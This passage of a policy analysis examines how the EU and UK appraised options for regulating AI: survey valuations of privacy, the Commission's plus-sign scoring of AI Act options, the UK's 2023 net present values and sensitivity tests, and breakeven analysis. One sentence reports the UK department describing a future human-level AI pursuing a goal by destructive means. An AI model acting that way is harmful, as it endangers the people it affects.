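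The Regulatory Scrutiny Board approved the draft impact assessment with reservations, but said it was unclear how credible the numbers were. The AI Liability Directive failed for political reasons. A committee of the Parliament called it premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*), and the Commission's explanation was "No foreseeable agreement" (IAPP, *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

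### Asking people what privacy is worth

When a harm rarely affects anyone's pay or reaches a court, economists can ask people directly how much they value avoiding it, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In 2019 Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein published a survey of 2,416 Americans about the privacy of their personal data. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep the data private, but would demand $80 a month to give access to it. If the median respondent is typical, a rule that protects 10 million people is worth $600 million a year using the first figure and $9.6 billion using the second.

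People are similarly inconsistent when they make real choices. In an experiment published in 2013, Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers gift cards. About half of those given an anonymous $10 card kept it when they could swap it for a $12 card that would link their purchases to their names. Only about one in ten of those given the $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one.

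An assessor who wanted to price control over automated decisions would have to choose between two survey questions. Suppose a rule lets people insist that a human review a refused loan. The assessor could ask what they would pay for this right, but that treats it as something they must buy, and people with little money can't offer much. The assessor could instead ask what they would accept to give it up, which treats the right as already theirs. The choice depends on who ought to hold the right, which a survey cannot settle.

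### Whether a rough figure is better than a blank

Leaving a harm's value blank in effect counts it as zero. A rough figure is usually closer to the truth, since hardly anyone thinks reducing discrimination is worth nothing. A rough figure is also easier to challenge than a blank, because a critic who sees a figure of 1% can argue for 3%.

But a figure that helps a government decide whether to regulate may not help it choose between ways of regulating. The 10% in the discrimination calculation is not specific to any option, so the benefit is £127 million whether the government chooses voluntary principles or a strict new regulator. To compare the options, an assessor needs a separate percentage for each. Frontier Economics could not say which of its two scenarios would reduce harm more, and concluded that estimating the money value of the harm prevented "appears impossible".

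It also matters whether a proxy is imprecise or measures the wrong thing. Pay gaps are an imprecise measure of discrimination, but they tend to widen when discrimination gets worse, so an assessor can publish a range and let readers judge. Profits from trust can rise even as harm rises, for instance if companies get better at hiding their products' faults, and a wider range would not correct that error.

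Pricing only some harms can distort a decision. Suppose two rules cost £5 million each, one against biased hiring and the other against manipulative chatbots. If neither benefit is priced, both rules have a net present value of −£5 million, and a minister has to read the descriptions to choose between them. If an assessor then values the reduction in biased hiring at £8 million, that rule's net present value rises to +£3 million while the chatbot rule's stays at −£5 million. The chatbot rule now looks worse by comparison, even though there is no new evidence about its benefit.

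Whether a harm gets a price may have little to do with how serious it is. Frontier Economics found published cost estimates for discrimination, online harassment and fake news. It set privacy aside as a matter for data protection law, and excluded social scoring and autonomous weapons because they were too sensitive. The consultants warned against looking only at the quantified results, because those results left out a main benefit of regulation, the removal of harm. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology then kept the discrimination estimate out of its totals but included the one for trust, so the only benefit in its net present value is extra profit for AI companies.

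## Scoring options with symbols: the EU's assessment of the AI Act

Qualitative scoring means rating options with symbols or words instead of amounts of money. The European Commission used this method in 2021 to choose between five versions of the AI Act.

### How scoring works

As in the multi-criteria analysis described earlier, the assessor picks criteria and scores each option against the baseline. She can then weight the scores and combine them into a single ranking, or keep them separate and explain why she prefers one option.

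Suppose she scores three ways of regulating hiring software from 0 (worst) to 3 (best) and tries three sets of weights:

| Option | Protection | Low cost | Legal certainty | Average, equal weights | Average, protection 60% | Average, low cost 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | **2.2** |
| Rules for large employers | 2 | 2 | 2 | **2.0** | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rules for all employers | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.7 | **2.2** | 1.0 |

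When one criterion counts for 60%, the other two count for 20% each. The scores stay the same, but each option comes first under a different set of weights.

An assessor who counts plus signs also assumes that every step on the scale is equally large. Three plus signs mean a better result than two, but they don't show how much better. If the top score in the table is worth 5 points instead of 3, the voluntary label and the rules for all employers both average 2.3 with equal weights, and the rules for large employers drop from first place to last.

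### The Commission's options and ratings

The European Commission numbered the five options listed earlier. Option 1 was the voluntary label, and option 2 meant separate laws for particular uses of AI as problems appeared. Option 3 set binding requirements for a list of high-risk uses. These requirements covered data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. Option 3+ added voluntary codes of conduct for all other AI. Industry would write the codes, and the Commission would not approve or enforce them, but a company that falsely claimed to follow one would commit an unfair commercial practice. Option 4 applied the requirements of option 3 to every AI system.

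The Commission judged effectiveness by four objectives: safe AI that respects fundamental rights, legal certainty for investors, better enforcement, and a single market without conflicting national rules. It also judged efficiency, coherence with other EU policies, and proportionality, meaning whether an option went further than necessary. On its scale, 0 means the same as the baseline, + partially better, ++ better and +++ much better. These were its written verdicts, with the matching symbols for the four objectives:

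| Option | Safety and rights | Legal certainty | Enforcement | Single market | Efficiency | Coherence | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | Cost effective | Partial | Proportionate |
| 2. Separate laws | + | + | + | + | Cost effective | Partial | Proportionate |
| 3. Rules for high-risk AI | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | Cost effective | Full | Proportionate |
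| 3+. Option 3 with voluntary codes | ++ | ++ | ++ | +++ | Cost effective | Full | Proportionate |
| 4. Rules for all AI | +++ | ++ | +++ | ++ | Not cost effective | Full | Disproportionate |

The European Commission told readers to compare its symbols only within each column. Option 4 has one more plus than option 3+ for safety and rights, and one fewer for the single market. Readers may conclude that option 4 protects people better, but they may not weigh the extra plus against the missing one. The warning is sensible, since a plus in one column need not be worth the same as a plus in another. However, it means that readers cannot use the symbols alone to choose between options with different strengths.

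The Commission published no weights for the columns. Option 3+ beats options 1, 2 and 3 whatever the weights, because it is at least as good as each of them in every column and better in at least one. Only the comparison between option 3+ and option 4 needs a judgement about weights.

### Where rules for all AI lost

Option 4 came first on safety and rights because it would also cover systems just below the threshold for high risk, and on enforcement because authorities could check every system. It only tied with option 3+ on legal certainty. It would give the same certainty to more companies, but the European Commission marked it down for the legal complexity it would impose on harmless applications.

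The option of regulating all AI fell behind for the first time on the single market. The Commission accepted that such rules would raise trust everywhere and leave governments no reason to pass their own laws. However, it thought the extra costs might reduce the number of AI products and shrink the market, so it rated the option ++.

Option 3+ got +++ because companies could use the codes to show that their low-risk products were trustworthy. The Commission expected "significantly higher" trust than under option 3, although it did not know how many companies would use the codes and gave no estimate. By contrast, it rated the voluntary label no better than the baseline on safety and rights, partly because uptake was uncertain. One reason to treat the two differently is that the codes would supplement binding rules while the label would stand alone, but the third plus still depends on companies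 volunteering.

Adding up the symbols for the four objectives, despite the Commission's warning, gives option 4 ten pluses and option 3+ nine. If the objectives have different weights but each extra plus within an objective counts the same, option 4 stays ahead unless the single market has more weight than safety, rights and enforcement combined. Option 4 therefore lost on efficiency and proportionality, not on effectiveness.

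On efficiency, option 4 was much more expensive than option 3+. The European Commission put the maximum cost of option 4 at about €3 billion for compliance and €1 billion to €3 billion for verification. For the binding part of option 3+, it estimated €100 million to €500 million for compliance and around €100 million for verification. Option 4's extra plus for safety and rights and its extra plus for enforcement would therefore together cost roughly €3.4 billion to €5.8 billion.

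The Commission wrote that an increase in trust would compensate for the costs only "to little extent", because most of the additional applications do not rely on trust. It weighed the costs against commercial confidence but not against the additional protection, which had earned option 4 its top rating. A system can harm people whether or not they trust it. A landlord's tenant-screening software, for example, could unfairly reject applicants.

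The European Commission objected that option 4 was disproportionate because it would burden every application regardless of risk, at a much higher total cost and with "no or only small additional benefits". The cost thus counted against option 4 in three columns, as a cause of a smaller market, as poor efficiency and as a disproportionate burden. There is some justification for counting it under both efficiency and proportionality, because a rule can be worth its cost and still go further than necessary if a milder rule would achieve as much. But the Commission had already found that the milder rule would achieve less.

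The best argument for the Commission's choice is that most AI poses little risk. If the high-risk list covers the systems that do nearly all the damage, regulating the rest would cost billions and prevent very little harm. The Commission added that the burden might stop companies from developing low-risk tools that protect rights, such as software that detects bias. This may well be correct, but it would mean that going from ++ to +++ on safety and rights brought a small improvement at an enormous extra cost, which the symbols cannot show. To check the argument, a reader would need at least a rough estimate of how much harm comes from AI outside the high-risk list, and the Commission gave none.

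### Benefits in words, costs in euros

The European Commission also summarised the benefits and costs of its preferred option in two tables. Their main entries were:

| Effect | Who gains or pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights | Citizens | Not quantifiable |
| More beneficial applications | Citizens | Not quantifiable |
| Higher trust and legal certainty | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
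| Higher uptake of AI | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
| Meeting the requirements, one-off cost | Businesses | €6,000 to €7,000 per application |
| Meeting the requirements, recurring cost | Businesses | €5,000 to €8,000 per application |
| Verifying compliance | Businesses | €3,000 to €7,500 per application |
| Supervision | National authorities | 1 to 25 full-time staff per country |

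Both benefits to citizens fell into the Commission's category of effects that are impossible to calculate. Its example of such an effect was the economic value of avoiding infringements of fundamental rights. Both benefits to businesses fell into the category of effects that could in theory be calculated with more data or assumptions.

The Commission did have one monetary estimate of a benefit. The European Parliament's research service had calculated that a common EU framework on AI ethics, compared with separate national measures, could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. The Commission mentioned this in a footnote to its discussion of costs but left it out of the benefits table. That was probably wise, because the figure measures economic growth rather than harm prevented. It could also be used to justify almost any common framework, so it could not help anyone choose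 between options 3+ and 4.

### How the Commission calculated the costs

The cost figures came from a supporting study by outside consultants. They estimated how long a typical company would need to meet each requirement for one AI system and multiplied the time by €32 an hour, the EU average for information and communication work. Companies objected that €32 was too low, and the European Commission replied that they operated in more advanced economies than the average. This gave a cost for each of the five requirements:

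| Requirement | Cost per system | Did the Commission count it in the total? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documentation | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No, because companies must make their products work anyway |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, because the user of the system pays for it |

The three counted items add up to €10,780. The Commission cut this by about a third, to €6,000–7,000, reasoning that companies would do some of the work without a law. It assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. Compliance would then cost 3.5 to 4.1% of that amount, which the Commission gave as roughly 4 to 5%.

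It then applied this percentage to the highest forecast of AI investment in the EU in 2025:

€65 billion × 4 to 5% ≈ €3 billion

The compliance cost of option 4 is €3 billion. For option 3, the Commission assumed that between 5% and 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Multiplying €3 billion by these shares gives €150 million to €450 million, which the Commission widened to €100 million to €500 million.

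Several of these inputs are weak. The Commission cited three commercial web pages about AI pricing for the average cost of an AI system. It could not count high-risk applications because legislators had not yet agreed on the list, so it reasoned that high risk was exceptional and could hardly exceed 15% of applications. The cost per system also hardly depends on the system's price, so its share of that price varies greatly between products. A cost of €7,000 is 35% of the price of a €20,000 system but 0.35% of the price of a €2 million one.

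The estimate of €100 million to €500 million leaves out the cost of human oversight, which may be its most important omission. The Commission expected oversight to cost each user €5,000 to €8,000 a year where a system needed it. If 100 employers use the same hiring program, they would together pay €500,000 to €800,000 a year, far more than the developer's one-off cost of €7,000.

Other choices pushed the estimate up. The consultants assumed that companies had done nothing to meet the requirements they costed, although some already met part of the law. The Commission also compared the costs with a world in which no country passed its own AI law, although it considered such laws likely. Complying with several national laws could have cost companies at least as much as complying with one EU law.

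The Commission published a range for costs despite the uncertainty. It multiplied a guess about the share of high-risk systems by a forecast of investment and an average price from the web, and the result is still useful as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It could have estimated some benefits in the same way, for instance by assuming a number of accidents and the share that the requirements would prevent.

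### Requirements that dropped out before the scoring

The European Commission made some important choices without scoring them. It kept the five requirements from an earlier policy paper and discarded four others: environmental and societal well-being, social responsibility and gender equality, privacy, and effective redress for people harmed by AI. It considered environmental and societal well-being too vague and too difficult to turn into duties that a company can carry out and an inspector can check.

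This is a fair objection to a general duty to promote social well-being, since no one could say when a company had done enough. The objection is weaker for the environment. The Commission described machine learning as energy-intensive, and electricity use is easy to measure, so it could have asked developers to report theirs. Privacy was different because EU data protection law already covered much of it.

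Under option 3+, the requirements that the Commission could specify became binding for high-risk AI. Environmental and social well-being was harder to define, so it became optional, and companies could still include it in their voluntary codes.

The Commission also decided beforehand who would check high-risk systems. It wrote that checks by independent bodies would protect fundamental rights more effectively than companies' internal checks. But it required independent checks only for safety components of products and for systems that identify people remotely in public places by their faces or other physical features. Most systems for recruitment or credit would need only an internal check.

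Outside checks for all high-risk AI would have cost more, but perhaps not prohibitively. The Commission estimated that verification costs 2 to 5% of development cost. If 15% of a €65 billion market is high-risk, the total is about €200 million to €490 million, compared with the €100 million the Commission expected for the narrower requirement. Companies without a quality management system would also have had to set one up, which could be expensive. Readers cannot tell from the scores whether the Commission was right that this was too much, because it rated options 3, 3+ and 4 on the same assumption about outside checks.

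Another discarded measure was an additional assessment of each system's effects on fundamental rights. Parliament and the Council later added a version of it to the final Act, as the duty on certain deployers described earlier. Politicians could still adopt a measure that had ranked low in the Act's impact assessment or been discarded.

The five options also left a wide gap between binding rules for an estimated 5 to 15% of AI and binding rules for all of it. The European Commission acknowledged that risk is a matter of degree, from zero to extremely high, but it did not include an option in between. Rules for the riskiest 30%, for example, would have cost about €900 million in compliance by the same method. Such an option might have scored better than option 3+ on safety and rights without option 4's costs.

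### Objections to the costs and to the scores

Critics who thought the law too expensive focused on the cost figures. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how EU rules might spread to other countries, adds the Commission's estimates for compliance and verification and gets 6 to 10% of investment in high-risk AI. It cautions that the true total could be higher, because the estimate omits voluntary codes and transparency duties for other AI, and because the supporting study put the figure at up to 17% of development costs. It answers the point about omissions by arguing that companies will adopt a code only if it makes business sense and that the transparency duties should cost little.

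The 17% estimate and the Commission's 4 to 5% use the same prices but count different work. All five requirements at full price come to €29,277, or 17% of €170,000. The Commission's figure leaves out oversight, robustness and the work companies would do anyway. The higher figure is therefore about right for a careless developer that also pays for oversight, but too high for one that already tests and documents its products. Before publication, the Commission's review body had asked for an explanation of such differences.

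In *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023), Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, puts the AI Act's cost at 30.5% of investment in high-risk AI (17% for compliance and 13.5% for verification), plus up to €330,000 per firm for a quality management system. He objects that the Commission never showed that the benefits exceed these costs. He also says that it ignored indirect costs, such as lost investment and jobs, and the cost of working out what vague obligations mean.

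Park attributes the 30.5% to the Commission, but the Commission's published estimate was at most 10%. His objection doesn't depend on the exact percentage, because without a figure for the benefits, the Commission could not have shown that they exceeded even 10% of investment.

He is partly right about indirect costs. The European Commission discussed some of them, such as higher prices for citizens, and used the prospect of a smaller market as an argument against option 4. But it gave no amounts and left the row for the indirect costs of meeting the requirements blank. Much as it did with the benefits to citizens, it described these costs but left them out of the totals.

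A higher cost figure would not have strengthened the case for option 4. At 30.5%, high-risk rules would cost about €1 billion to €3 billion and rules for all AI almost €20 billion, so the difference between them would grow. Park concludes that governments should write separate rules for different kinds of AI, which is closer to option 2. He argues that targeted rules could deliver the same benefits at lower cost. The Commission argued that separate laws would come late and leave gaps between them.

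Another objection to the scores is that the Commission explained each one in a paragraph but never said what would have earned a different one. It did not specify how many violations an option had to prevent, or how many people it had to protect, to count as "much better". Two careful assessors could read the same paragraph and disagree about whether the option deserved two pluses or three, with no way to show which of them was right.

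The Commission also gave fundamental rights no stated weight. They shared one of seven columns with safety, and legal certainty for investors had its own column. To recommend option 3+ over option 4, the Commission had to decide that the savings mattered more than the additional protection. Leaving the weights unstated can be defended because one can argue that weights are political and belong to elected legislators. According to the European Commission, industry and public authorities supported limiting the binding requirements to high-risk AI, while citizens and civil society were more likely to oppose this limit.

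An assessor could meet much of this criticism without putting a price on any right. She could define each symbol by the rough share of expected violations an option would prevent, with two pluses meaning at least half and three meaning at least nine-tenths. She could then publish the ranking under several sets of weights, including one that favours business and one that favours people assessed using AI. The Commission's case for option 3+ would be much stronger if it came first under all of them. If it came first only when cost weighed heavily, legislators would know that choosing it meant accepting that weighting.

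## Ratings beside a net present value: the UK's 2023 assessment of AI regulation

The European Commission compared its options for the AI Act mainly with symbols. In March 2023 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology calculated a net present value for each of its options and added ratings in words. Doing nothing had the best net present value, but the department recommended an option that it expected to cost £387 million.

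### The four options and their totals

The assessment accompanied a white paper, a document in which a UK government sets out proposals before drafting a law. The white paper listed five principles for AI, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions.

Under option 0, the government would change nothing. Under option 1, existing regulators, such as the data protection and medicines authorities, would apply the principles voluntarily. Option 2 would legally require these regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, and would set up a central team to coordinate the regulators and watch for new risks. Only option 3, which copied the EU's draft AI Act, would give companies new legal duties. It would create a new AI regulator, ban some uses, set requirements for high-risk systems and introduce fines of up to 6% of a company's global revenue.

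These were the main results over ten years, in millions of pounds where the department had a figure:

| | 0. Do nothing | 1. Voluntary principles | 2. Duty on regulators (preferred) | 3. Central regulator, binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct costs to business | 0 | 158.4 | 255.4 | 7,181.4 |
| Costs to government | 0 | 45.0 | 131.6 | 385.3 |
| Benefit from extra demand for AI | 0 | 35.9 | 35.9 | 56.7 |
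| **Net present value** | **0** | **−167.6** | **−351.1** | **−7,510.1** |
| Benefit: fewer AI risks and harms | – | Low | Medium | High |
| Benefit: better-informed consumers | – | Low | Low | High |
| Benefit: higher-quality AI | – | Low | Low | High |
| Benefit: clearer rules for business | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Cost: harmless uses of AI prevented | – | Low | Low | High |

The only benefit in the net present value is the extra profit for AI companies described earlier. The assessment describes the protection a rule might give people only in words. Each extra duty added costs but hardly any monetised benefit, so the net present value was almost bound to fall as the options became more protective. Option 3 had by far the worst total, yet the department wrote that it "provides the greatest benefits to consumers".

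The choice between options 1 and 2 also depended on the ratings. Option 2 costs £183.5 million more than option 1 and has the same monetised benefit, but its ratings for preventing harm and for clarity are medium rather than low. The department reasoned that regulators with a legal duty would be more likely to act, and that a central team could deal with risks that no single regulator covers. This is plausible, but like the Commission with its plus signs, the department never said how much harm an option had to prevent to get each rating.

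The assessment leaves some effects out of both its totals and its ratings. The department described how a future AI as capable as humans might pursue a harmless goal by destructive means, and mentioned risks as severe as human extinction. It called preparing for such risks "prudent and sensible". However, its table of benefits has no row for reducing them, so the comparison of options did not take this effect into account.

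The department also left out a possible commercial benefit. It had forecast that UK businesses would spend £119 billion on AI in 2025, or £139 billion if adoption went well. If better regulation closed 10 to 20% of that gap, businesses would spend an extra £2 billion to £4 billion a year. The department was right not to add the whole amount, because spending is not a net benefit. But even a 10% profit on £2 billion would be £200 million a year. That would easily make the net present value of option 2 positive, so its sign depended on which speculative benefit the department chose to count.

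### Where the £7.5 billion came from

Compliance makes up £6,664 million of option 3's costs, or 88%. The department multiplied a cost per AI system by the number of systems, using prices from the same supporting study that the European Commission had used for the AI Act. The Commission put one-off compliance and verification at €9,000 to €14,500 for a high-risk system, or about £7,900 to £12,800 at the department's exchange rate. The department used £36,981 per system, partly because it included the human oversight and robustness testing that the Commission had left out.

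The department also appears to have counted the full compliance cost of each system every year. It estimated compliance costs of £561.6 million for 2023, and its ten-year total is nearly twelve times as much, even after discounting. The Commission treated most of the compliance work as a one-off. If the department had done the same, its cost estimate for option 3 would have been billions of pounds lower.

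Most of the cost fell on companies that do not sell AI. The department assumed that 40% of companies using AI, or about 229,000 in 2023, had developed it in-house and would have to comply. They accounted for £512.8 million of that year's £561.6 million cost. Binding rules for only the 3,400 or so companies that sell AI would have cost them about £580 million in compliance over ten years, if their share of the total stayed the same. Such rules would not have covered, for example, a hiring tool that an employer builds for itself. They would still have been a middle option between no new duties on business and a copy of the EU's law, but the department did not assess them.

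Option 2 looks cheap largely because the department assumed that it would be. Companies would have no new legal duties, but the department expected some to change their practices anyway as regulators paid more attention to AI. It made four assumptions about how many would do so and how much they would spend:

| Assumption | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of EU compliance costs that each company pays | 10% | 10% | 100% |
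| Share of AI companies that act | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Share of companies using AI that act | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| Cost to a company using AI, relative to an AI company | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In its list of assumptions, the department marked all four red and wrote "No evidence to support this estimate" beside each. The first, that companies under option 2 would spend a tenth of what EU rules would cost them, has a large effect on the result. If they spent half, the option's net present value would be about −£1.2 billion instead of −£351 million.

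The department estimated smaller costs much more precisely. It calculated that one employee of a small AI company would take three minutes to read each of the white paper's 60 pages, which at £36.45 an hour comes to £109. Reading and understanding the rules accounts for £5.2 million of option 2's costs, but the assessment gives no figure for the harm that the rules should prevent.

### How the department chose option 2

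Since doing nothing had the highest net present value, the department needed another reason to act. It compared the options against three policy objectives: growth and prosperity, public trust, and the UK's position as a global leader in AI. For each objective it listed pros and cons. These were the main entries for options 2 and 3:

| Objective | Option 2: duty on regulators | Option 3: binding rules |
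|---|---|---|
| Growth and prosperity | **For:** clarity, small burdens, rules suited to each context, coordination. **Against:** some added burdens | **For:** clarity. **Against:** large burdens, inflexible, ignores context, likely to deter innovation |
| Public trust | **For:** more attention to AI, help for inexperienced regulators, focus on the highest risks. **Against:** no explicit new rights for consumers, no new powers to fill gaps | **For:** a single regulator to approach, significantly lower risks, new rights for consumers. **Against:** possible confusion over who is responsible |
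| Global leadership | **For:** international support, few trade barriers, a role in international forums, stronger UK regulators. **Against:** work needed to fit with EU rules | **For:** nothing. **Against:** dependence on EU changes, trade barriers with other countries, duplicated staff |

The department concluded, without weighting the objectives, that "on balance, option 2 is most likely to achieve the policy objectives". Option 2 does better on growth and leadership, and option 3 does better on public trust, so option 2 comes first unless trust is given much more weight than the other two objectives.

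The choice of objectives favoured this result. The department treated protecting people from AI as a way to build public trust, not as an objective in its own right. The three "high" ratings for consumers therefore counted only under trust, while the burden on companies counted against option 3 under growth and the related trade barriers counted against it under leadership. If reducing harm had been a fourth objective, each option would have led on two.

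Even so, the comparison gave the department a reasonable argument for preferring option 2 to doing nothing (option 0). The department noted that if it did nothing, the risks would remain, some regulators would lack the means to deal with them, and public distrust might eventually reduce demand for AI. UK guidance allows a department to choose an option with a negative net present value for reasons like these. It is harder to say whether unpriced benefits that could justify spending £351 million might also have justified spending more.

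### What the sensitivity tests changed

A sensitivity test shows how far a result moves when an uncertain assumption changes. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology ran four, with these effects on net present value in millions of pounds:

| What changed | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (central estimate) | −168 | −351 | −7,510 |
| More or fewer companies act | −339 to −108 | −519 to −261 | −10,537 to −4,354 |
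| Each company has twice as many AI systems | −275 | −553 | −14,174 |
| 33% are high-risk instead of 8% | −399 | −786 | −21,861 |
| Weaker or stronger effect on demand for AI | −199 to −82 | −383 to −265 | −7,559 to −7,379 |

Three of the tests changed costs, the fourth changed AI companies' profits, and none changed the amount of harm that regulation would prevent. Doing nothing ranks first in every row, followed by options 1, 2 and 3, and no plausible change to the assumed costs or profits could have altered that order.

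In two of the tests, the department also considered only how costs might be higher. It took the 33% from a survey in which a third of respondents said the EU might class them as high-risk. It did not test a share below 8%, although the European Commission thought the share could be as low as 5%.

The department then treated uncertainty about costs as a reason to reject option 3. It wrote that the first test "provides rationale for not implementing" the option, because the burden on business could be larger than estimated. The fourth test showed that the monetised benefits were just as unreliable, ranging from £4.2 million to £121.6 million for option 2. This time, the department concluded instead that readers should give more weight to the qualitative analysis, in which option 3 had the highest ratings for consumers.

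Uncertainty about harm could have counted in favour of option 3 in the same way. If its rules prevented harm worth £100 million a year, the benefit over ten years would be about £0.8 billion, and the net present value would still be roughly −£6.7 billion. If they prevented harm worth £2 billion a year, the net present value would be about +£9.1 billion. The department had no evidence to choose between these amounts. But if it had published a range, ministers could have seen that the case against binding rules depended on an assumption about harm as well as assumptions about costs.

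### The government's defence

The department said that the effects of the options "can not be accurately estimated at this stage". It explained that this was a consultation-stage assessment, written to collect evidence for a final version, and that UK guidance lets departments rely on qualitative analysis while major decisions are still open. It published its calculations partly to show how it proposed to do them later.

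The department had good reasons for this caution. No country had run a law like the AI Act for long enough to evaluate it. AI systems differed too much for one trial or survey to represent them, and the effects of option 2 would depend on decisions that regulators had not yet made. The department therefore proposed to "test and learn" by starting with light measures, monitoring the results and asking Parliament for any powers that regulators lacked. It acknowledged that option 2 might not address every risk and that new laws would lag behind new dangers, but it judged the delay acceptable, partly because it considered the UK's parliamentary system "fast and reliable" by international standards.

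These points justify publishing rough numbers better than they justify how the department used them. If no one could estimate the effects accurately, the £7.5 billion was a weak reason to reject option 3. Testing and learning also requires measuring harm. The department planned to track the share of people who had experienced harm from AI, but it had no source for that figure and was still trying to add a question to a regular survey.

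The consultation was unlikely to fill this gap. The department asked respondents to check its estimates of compliance costs, regulators' staff and the number of companies affected. It also asked whether it had described the harms fully, but not how large they were or what preventing them would be worth. The only work it announced on measuring harm for the final assessment was an experiment on how ranking and recommendation software affects online shoppers.

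### What became of the duty and of a UK AI law

The government began without the legal duty that distinguished its preferred option. According to the assessment, the government intended to introduce the duty when Parliament had time, but would drop it if the voluntary version worked well enough. In its February 2024 reply to the consultation, the government said regulators would have no new statutory duty at first, but it still expected to add one after a trial period, according to Data Protection Report's *UK Government's response to AI White Paper consultation* (2024).

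In its reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that the government had started to build the central team and had set aside £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills. The department also accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, and made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. This was close to the kind of middle option missing from the 2023 assessment. But the government would legislate only "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do".

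By December 2026 it had still not done so. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants countries to agree on common safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, and plans to pursue this through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The duty on regulators needed legislation, so it appears never to have taken effect. The promised final assessment does not seem to have appeared either, which is unsurprising, since departments write one when they are ready to introduce a measure.

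The UK has therefore ended up somewhere between options 1 and 2, with voluntary principles and some central support. The department expected voluntary principles to reduce harm only a little, and it rated option 2 higher partly because of the duty. Its confidence in Parliament's speed also looks misplaced. In 2023 it warned that the EU's draft, written before ChatGPT, would be very hard to change. But the EU added rules for the models behind chatbots before passing the Act, and has since amended it.

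*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that could not agree on how far AI rules should go or which risks they should cover. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

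A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued that a national law could not slow the most advanced AI, as Corbett (2026) reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Reynolds also rejected compulsory outside testing of AI models before release, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026), and warned that tighter rules could make it harder for Britain to use the American systems it depends on.

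Losing access to these systems could be a serious cost to the whole economy. The department barely considered this in its 2023 assessment. It mentioned that differences between national rules might keep foreign suppliers out of the UK, but it assumed that such barriers would not last and put no figure on them. An assessment of a future AI bill would need to examine how likely companies are to withhold their models, and which requirements would make them do so. Without that, ministers would have to weigh the cost against the benefit with no monetary estimate of either.

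## Breakeven analysis: how large the unpriced benefit must be

An assessor who does not know what a rule's protection is worth can still calculate the minimum value that would cover the rule's cost. This is breakeven analysis, which US guidance also calls threshold analysis. It helps because people can often judge whether something is worth at least a certain amount without knowing its exact value. Hardly anyone could put a price on being unfairly rejected for a job, but most people would agree that avoiding it is worth more than £5.

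### The calculation

Let C be the cost of a rule, B its monetised benefits, and N the number of units of harm it prevents, such as unfair rejections. The monetised benefits fall short of the cost by C − B, so the rule breaks even if preventing one unit is worth

v = (C − B) / N

The testing rule for hiring software in the earlier example costs £10 million, saves £8.4 million in legal disputes after discounting, and prevents 500 unfair rejections a year for three years. Discounted at 3.5%, like the money, those 1,500 rejections are equivalent to about 1,400 today. The rule therefore breaks even if preventing one rejection is worth £1.6 million ÷ 1,400, or about £1,140.

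Sometimes an assessor has a value for each unit but does not know how many units the rule will prevent. She can then solve for the number:

N = (C − B) / v

If preventing one rejection is worth £12,600, the bottom of the tribunals' middle band, the rule needs to prevent only about 45 a year.

If she has only an estimate of the total harm in money, H, she can solve for the share of it that the rule must prevent:

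s = (C − B) / H

The unknown can also be a probability, such as the chance that a rule averts a disaster.

### Floors, ceilings and comparisons

Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis whenever an agency lacks the information for a full cost-benefit analysis. He thinks it works best when the agency can set a lower or upper bound on the benefit. If a rule costs $200 million a year and its benefits are certainly worth at least that much, the agency can go ahead without knowing whether they are worth $250 million or $2 billion. An upper bound can rule a measure out. A $500 million rule that prevents a few cases of fairly harmless water pollution fails on any reasonable valuation.

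For the hiring rule, tribunal awards could provide a lower bound on the benefit per person. The smallest award for hurt feelings is £1,300, which is above the breakeven value of £1,140, so the rule passes. However, the margin is small and depends on the estimate of 500 people a year.

Without a bound, an agency can compare the breakeven value with prices that governments already use. Sunstein lists several from the US Environmental Protection Agency: $100,000 to $200,000 for a non-fatal heart attack, $21,000 for chronic lung disease and $430 for an emergency visit for asthma. He also suggests treating the value of a statistical life as a ceiling for harms less serious than death. Given these figures, an AI rule would be hard to defend if it broke even only when preventing one unfair loan refusal was worth $1 million, and much easier to defend if the breakeven value was $400.

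If there is no useful comparison either, the agency can still state the conditions under which the rule would be worth its cost. Sunstein imagines a $200 million rule to clean up lakes and rivers. Each improvement must be worth $10 million if the rule improves 20 small ones, which seems unlikely, but only $1,000 if it improves 200,000. An agency that does not know how many the rule would improve should admit this and find out. If it adopts the rule anyway, Sunstein concedes, it may be relying on a hunch, but it will have published its assumptions, so critics can dispute them and test them against later evidence.

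### What the UK's AI options would have needed to prevent

The calculation below applies the same method to the UK's 2023 options for AI. It uses the department's published totals and its discrimination estimate of £127 million before rounding, but the calculation is not the department's own.

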